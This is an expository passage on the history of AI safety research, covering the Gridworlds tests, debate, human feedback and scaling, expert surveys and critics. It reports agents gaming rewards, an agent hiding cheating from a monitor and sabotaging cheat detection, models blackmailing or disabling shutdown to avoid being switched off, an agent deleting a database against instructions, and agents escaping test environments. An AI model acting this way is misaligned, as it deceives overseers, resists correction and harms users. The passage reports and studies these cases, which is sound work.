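DeepMind's safety team wanted a shared test that would do for AI safety what ImageNet had done for vision. The team's paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes small simulated worlds, at most ten squares by ten, in which a system moves one square at a time. The system usually earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. In each world, a second score, hidden from the system, measures whether it did what the designers intended.

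The visible and hidden scores differ in four of the eight problems, so the stated goal is incomplete. In the other four the scores are the same, but something makes the goal hard to reach safely. The team tested two recent reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow, the latter developed from the 2013 Atari player.

| Problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | A button disables a mechanism that stops the system half the time | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow did not care about interruptions |
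| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good | Both ignored the damage |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Reward gaming | A gardener can put a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato plant look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Self-modification | Drinking whisky earns 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; a variant of Rainbow learned not to |
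| Distributional shift | The way past a lake of lava moves by one square after training | Both averaged worse than −70 points |
| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance hides the reward in one of two boxes | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow did badly against the enemy |
| Safe exploration | A robot must cross an island without ever touching the water | Both learned the way, after entering the water more than 100 times |

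The first two results follow from arithmetic. A system that leaves the button alone scores 42 points if nothing stops it. If the mechanism stops it, it loses a point on each of the 100 steps in the episode, so its average is about (42 − 100) / 2 = −29. Pressing the button first takes four more steps but guarantees 38 points, which makes it the better choice under the visible score. In the side-effects world, pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points and the careful detour earns 43. The hidden score, which the system cannot observe, takes off 10 points for the trapped box, leaving 35.

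The failures on the first four problems are therefore weak evidence about A2C or Rainbow in particular. The designers had built the worlds so that maximising the visible score led to the wrong behaviour, and both systems maximised it. DeepMind's researchers admitted that this could seem unfair, but said it was deliberate, because real goals will also be incomplete and designers need methods that cope with this. They warned against tuning a system to the hidden scores, since a remedy is useful only if it works in worlds its designer has not seen.

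"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) argued that incomplete goals deserved higher priority than failures to achieve a correctly specified goal. A system that falls into lava loses points and so has a reason to improve, but a system with a faulty reward function has no reason to correct it. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about wrong values in 2013.

The absent supervisor environment was the closest anyone had come to testing Bostrom's treacherous turn. "AI Safety Gridworlds" compared the problem to diesel cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. The supervisor was absent in half of the training episodes, so the A2C and Rainbow agents learned from experience that the shortcut then carried no penalty. They did not plan or hide anything, whereas Bostrom had worried about a system that would work this out for itself.

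Researchers still use the worlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them and adds written versions of the same problems set in office tasks, such as moving a database.

### Debate

Comparing clips works only if people can tell which one is better. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei asked how people could train a system whose answers they cannot judge, and proposed a contest between two copies of it. Both copies see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns a reward. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

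The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better until the debater for Alaska points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The debater for Bali replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare everything about the two places, because the debate has narrowed the question to one easily checked fact. If the debaters are good enough, each picks their strongest point, so one short line of argument stands in for all the arguments they could have made.

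Irving and his colleagues supported their debate proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only questions that she can solve quickly. If someone gives her an answer to check, she can also handle problems like a large sudoku, whose solution is hard to find but easy to verify. If two perfect debaters argue in front of her, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

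For example, suppose one debater claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172, and the judge has no time to count. The debater must then say how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if the debater's two figures add up to 173, at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the debater must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

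The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without errors. Irving and his colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach anything like this limit.

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits from MNIST. A neural network, the judge, was trained to recognise a digit from only six of its pixels, chosen at random from the parts with ink. It was right 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The player arguing for the wrong digit could not fake a pixel, but could pick misleading ones.

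| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Chosen in a debate | Debate in which the liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The best-known result, 88.9% accuracy, comes from games in which the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The honest player could then pick pixels that ruled out that digit, and had to beat all nine possible lies for an image to count as a success. When the liar could keep its options open, accuracy rose only to 74.4%. Making the liar commit accounted for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds of it with four. This agrees with the theory, since a liar who can keep changing the story never has to defend any one claim. The lies that succeeded often passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the players could not expose them by revealing a blank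 pixel where, for example, an 8 needs ink.

The experiment shows that a weak judge can learn more from two opposed advisers, one of whom is lying, than from evidence picked at random. It does not show that debate makes a system honest. The researchers decided in advance which player would tell the truth, and neither player learned anything, because a search program chose their moves. The judge was a network, not a person, so the players could not flatter it or appeal to its prejudices. Most importantly, the players could only reveal true pixels, whereas debaters who use words can make false statements that the judge cannot check.

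Irving and his colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say whatever they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel. In informal games the honest player usually won. If the liar says a cat's green eye is a blade of grass, for example, the honest player can point out that there should then be more green above or below it. The researchers had not yet run a formal experiment, and they noted that debate might work for cats and dogs but not for difficult moral questions. They worried most that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If the first debater says something false that the judge already believes, a correct reply may not change her mind.

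DeepMind's research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), called the digit experiment promising but left open whether lying is still harder than refuting a lie when the facts are difficult to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a researcher named Kovařík had by then used debate to train an image classifier. But Irving and his colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, and the conversational programs of 2018 were far too weak for that.

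## From 2019: language models test the early work and its critics

Irving and his colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, which the programs of 2018 could not conduct. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several paragraphs of mostly coherent English. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next one more probable, with the penalty calculated as it was for AlexNet. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

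Andrew Ng had argued that the supply of labelled examples limited what deep learning could do. Training a language model doesn't require people to label examples, because the right answer is the next word in the text. GPT-2 trained on about eight million web pages without such labels, and it also learned to do a little translation and summarising.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI at first released only a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. In a conversation that Anthropic published, an Anthropic founder recalls getting GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that this could matter a great deal for policy. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had called the delay a publicity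 stunt, and critics repeated the complaint on a much larger scale in 2026.

In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, Irving and Amodei, taught a version of GPT-2 from human comparisons, as Christiano and others had taught the simulated robot its backflip. Raters picked the best of four pieces of text, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The language model was then free to look for text that scored highly, including nonsense that happened to fool the reward model. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues had it maximise

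r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)).

Here r is the reward model's score for the text y, written in response to the prompt x. The fraction compares π, the probability that the new model gives this text, with ρ, the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. The number β sets the size of the penalty for straying from the original. Suppose, for illustration, that a cheerful sentence scores 3 and the logarithm is 5, while the word "wonderful" repeated forty times scores 5 and the logarithm is 40. With β at 0.1, the total is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the sentence and 5 − 4 = 1 for the repetition, so the model learns to write the sentence.

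About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model's writing more cheerful. Summarizing went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters liked the results, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters were using simple rules of thumb and that the model was exploiting those rules. Once, while the researchers were asleep, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that raters would score low. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and by morning the model wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

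Amodei's safety team at OpenAI also worked on making language models larger. Anthropic's founders, several of whom took part, say they thought forecasting AI's progress would get people to take safety seriously. They also say the existing models were too weak to learn much from human feedback, which one founder calls "the whole reason for scaling these models up". At a time when many expected that powerful AI would not understand human values, they hoped that a model trained on human writing would have to learn what people leave unsaid.

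In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI reported that a language model's average penalty on new text, L, falls along a smooth curve as the number of weights, N, rises:

L is proportional to N^(−0.076),

provided that data and computing power do not run short. A model ten times larger therefore has a penalty about 16% lower. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, had 175 billion weights, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and the formula predicts a penalty about 30% lower. The formula does not show what a model with a given penalty can do. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any further training.

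GPT-3 continued text well but was bad at following instructions. Early in 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the full GPT-3. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

Scaling set off a race between companies, and the founders now run one of them, so they have a reason to remember the work as safety research. MIRI had expected its mathematics to help far more with safety than with building powerful AI. OpenAI's safety team cannot claim this for scaling, which made AI much more capable. The founders' account of the technical connection is still plausible, because a model can't be taught to follow instructions it doesn't understand.

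### What became of the early problems

Reward hacking has become an everyday problem for companies that build AI. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster version of a program, but it searched the running software for the answer the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Yudkowsky had described this kind of behavior in 2013, when he argued that an AI could know the difference between a smile and happiness and still go on producing smiles.

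OpenAI had found a partial remedy that March. Its model often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to cheat, so a second model could read the reasoning and flag the cheating. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing this, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had worried that a capable agent might avoid tripwires in this way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became less trustworthy elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

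*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described reward hacking years before it mattered commercially, but the paper's remedies, such as combining several rewards, have not solved it. The founder who later said that the paper had chosen the wrong problems was too harsh about this one.

Human feedback spread further than any other early method. Its main weakness, which Christiano and colleagues had noticed in 2017, is that people can reward only what looks good to them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

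The 2016 proposals for scalable oversight were about a robot that seldom observes its reward. Researchers now mostly study how AI can help people judge AI, or judge it in their place. Anthropic's founders recall that one of their first projects was to write a list of principles for a language model and have the model compare its own behaviour with them, which sounded crazy at the time. It worked because such models are good at multiple-choice questions, so a model can pick which of two answers better fits a principle, and training can use its choice in place of a person's. This saves a great deal of human work, but a model that judges similar models may share their blind spots, just as the camera and the floor sensor both missed the dirt in the cupboard.

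Debate has a mixed record too. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a flaw they had seen in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that both sides know it contains an error but neither can find it. Irving's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming perfect debaters. Language models made more realistic tests possible. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue over questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could back their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story, so the judges had some facts they could rely on, as the judge in the digit experiment did with true pixels.

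Instrumental convergence is the hardest of the early claims to judge. In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 leading models from several companies into a fictional office. In the best-known test, a model had access to company emails showing that an executive was about to switch it off and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. That year Palisade Research, another non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it.

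This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, but there are other explanations. Two DeepMind researchers found that resistance disappeared in their version of Palisade's test once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. Palisade then clarified its own instructions and still saw some models resist. In the office test, Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The models had also learned from many stories in which a threatened character fights back, so they may have been continuing a familiar plot without calculating anything like expected utility. The explanation affects the remedy, because changing the training text might stop imitation but would do little about a real incentive.

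Language models began as tools in Karnofsky's sense, software that only displays its advice. Companies then gave them control of browsers, files and programs to save users the time of checking every step, as one of Karnofsky's commenters had predicted in 2012.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase. The problem has since become practical. In July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating live data from test data and making it easier to restore a backup. Engineers now usually limit what an agent can reach and make its actions reversible. The solution Amodei and colleagues favoured in 2016, subtracting a general measure of impact from the agent's reward, has had little influence on this practice.

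Safe exploration has mostly faded as a separate topic for language models, though it still matters for robots. A language model learns most of what it knows from text, without acting, and then practises on computers that its developers have isolated from the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems, so developers can no longer assume that practice is harmless.

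Publication counts give a rough idea of where the effort has gone. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers at ten major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them into 19 topics. Interpretability has 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422 and continues, in spirit, the work on adversarial examples. Scalable oversight has 113, and the kind of theory that MIRI pursued has 37. Side effects, safe exploration and reward hacking have no separate headings. Scheming and deception, the nearest heading to Bostrom's treacherous turn, has only 14, but companies publish much of the work on it in their own reports, which the count excludes.

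### Were the critics right about timing?

The most common objection in the 2010s was that powerful AI was too far off to study. The forecasts of the time can now be compared with events. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to reach 20 of 32 listed milestones within ten years, but they were much more cautious about the abilities that worried Bostrom. The table adds a question from a later survey, which Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared with what happened.

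| Ability | Year of survey | Forecast for a 50% chance | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it in 2022 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2061 | Not reached |
| Do an AI researcher's job | 2016 | 80 to 124 years, depending on the respondents' region | Not reached |
| Solve a mathematical problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | 2024 | About 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

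The forecast about AI researchers may turn out to be the worst of these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that sometime in 2027 a company will do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI, unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. They rely on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. These forecasters have long expected fast progress, but even they called the acceleration very unexpected.

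People continued to underestimate AI progress after ChatGPT. Todd compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He attributes part of his error to misreading the shape of such curves. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had read it as a gain of two points.

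Todd has argued publicly since 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, so the conclusion supports his view, but he also counts his own wrong predictions. His review includes one prediction that favours the sceptics. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

On timing, Ng's "few hundred years" and Brooks's talk of centuries look badly wrong, although nobody has yet built a machine that does everything better than people. The record is mixed on the critics' other objection, that nobody could make an unknown technology safe. Human feedback began with simulated robots and Atari games and became part of ChatGPT within about five years, so some useful work was possible before anyone knew what powerful AI would look like. But the impact penalties, the off-switch game and most of MIRI's mathematics described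 machines that start with a reward or utility function. Companies instead built powerful AI by predicting text, so a researcher who designed safety measures for the expected machines in 2015 would have had to start again in 2020.

### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He was struck that GPT-4 knew far more than any person, though it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Identical copies of a program can also share what each learns, which people can do only slowly, by talking. Alexander quotes Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity as "between 10% and 50%".

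By about 2016, Yoshua Bengio had accepted that the worry was valid, but he did not think it urgent. After ChatGPT, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years, and he turned much of his research to safety. He also wrote that he had looked away from the danger because he found it hard to consider that his life's work might do great harm. Both men had known the argument for danger for years, and they changed their minds when they saw what the machines could do, as Selman thought many of his colleagues had done a decade earlier.

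The third pioneer of deep learning, Yann LeCun, has not changed his mind. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that fears of an existential threat were "complete B.S." He thinks language models lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them larger will not fix this. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of AI. Alexander points out that LeCun now runs a company worth $3 billion, so his reassurance has a commercial side too.

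Ng did not change his mind either. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google to talk about the threat. In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

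Surveys show the wider field moving in the same direction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047. That date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward 13 years over the following year, during which ChatGPT was released. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

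The next survey took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the result in its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Alexander, over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority was 72%, up from 48% in 2016. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

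Although these figures are good evidence of what AI researchers believe, they are poor evidence of what will happen. Grace and colleagues cited a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and the AI researchers who gave these probabilities seem to have been off by almost three decades in their forecast for mathematics. The surveys do refute Etzioni's 2016 argument, based on his poll of AAAI fellows, that serious researchers are not worried.

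### More papers, two camps

Safety research is no longer a fringe subject at the main conferences. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Silva used language models to classify almost 70,000 titles and abstracts and checked samples by hand. The definition is fairly narrow. It covers the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems and excludes general work on the reliability of image classifiers. A broader definition would include more papers and probably show a slower rise, because that kind of work was already common in 2020.

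In 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The two fields had drifted apart after Crawford's article in 2016. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship in 6,442 papers on the two subjects and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. More than 85% of the links between the fields came from just 5% of the papers, so the connection depends on a few people. However, the study sorted papers by keywords, and by that test about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so many have at least some contact with the other field's subject.

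Silva shows how separating safety research from ethics research can cause problems. Several studies have found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models polite, work badly for speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but the studies were published as ethics research. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts. This is partly because Silva's definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss that a safeguard harms some of its users.

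In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 on ethics and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. They recommend joint work on such problems. They also warn against leaving fairness to one group and alignment to the other, because problems that involve both can then be neglected. Amodei had defended roughly that division of labour in 2016.

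### Is the fear a corporate device?

Public argument about extinction intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within a few years, and that they often sound more frightened in private than in the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his denial that this was "a marketing stunt" and reports that researchers at several laboratories then spoke up. Christiano also spoke up, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

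Coxon had good reason to expect to be accused of marketing. Alexander distinguishes three versions of the accusation. One is that companies call their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. Another is that they want to distract from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version, Ng's, is that they hope for rules that would let only a few large firms build AI. Alexander thinks all three are plainly false. He argues that independent researchers are as worried as company staff, and that people like Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked millions of dollars by leaving.

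He also argues that the heads of the companies held these views before they had companies, and the 2010s provide unusually good evidence for this. Amodei was still a biophysicist when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Legg gave his warning in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and had no product. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to announce OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Nobody could have profited from such warnings at the time, when the whole field spent less than $2 million a year and an AI researcher who talked about extinction risked looking foolish.

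This refutes the claim that companies invented the danger, but it does not show that their present statements are free of self-interest. A company may sincerely fear an uncontrolled race and also prefer rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Hedley recalls that people at OpenAI in 2017 responded to a plan to prevent a race with questions about raising money and winning, which suggests that both motives were present there. The early record also covers only the founders, and most people who now work at these companies joined after the money arrived. In any case, neither Ng's suspicion nor Amodei's sincerity in 2013 settles whether the danger is real.

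Some critics object to the scenarios rather than to anyone's motives. One is Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents authors and programmers suing AI companies. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) finds it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of confinement, but says that tales of rogue machines and superviruses express fear without pointing to any realistic policy. He expects a catastrophe to come from a failure of alignment much sooner than from a machine's malice. Russell had said much the same in 2014, and Butterick disagrees largely with the newspapers.

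### A newer kind of sceptic

The most developed sceptical position in 2026 drops the premise that Ng and Brooks relied on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but deny that its abilities will determine how fast that happens. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years however fast a machine designs the molecule, and similar delays arise wherever people and organisations have to change how they work. The position grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species.

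Kapoor and colleagues criticise both many company leaders and their fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. This assumption leads the leaders to promise a century of progress in a few years and the opponents to see no defence except slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues are almost as critical of people who want to keep every profession and institution as it is, and would like to see, for example, whether computer simulations could safely shorten drug trials. They regard alignment as one defence among several and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents when a model goes wrong.

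They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own development. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents carried out research projects and wrote them up, but expert reviewers rejected the papers. Lifland and colleagues conclude the opposite from the speed-up inside Anthropic. The two findings are compatible for now, because AI can make human researchers much faster before it can replace them.

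AI has had no visible effect on employment and national income so far, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' view well, though it would also be expected if the effects were a few years late. Their argument is weakest against the danger that Bostrom described, because an agent that breaks into a computer system does not have to wait for slow institutions to give permission, as the makers of a useful drug do before they can sell it.
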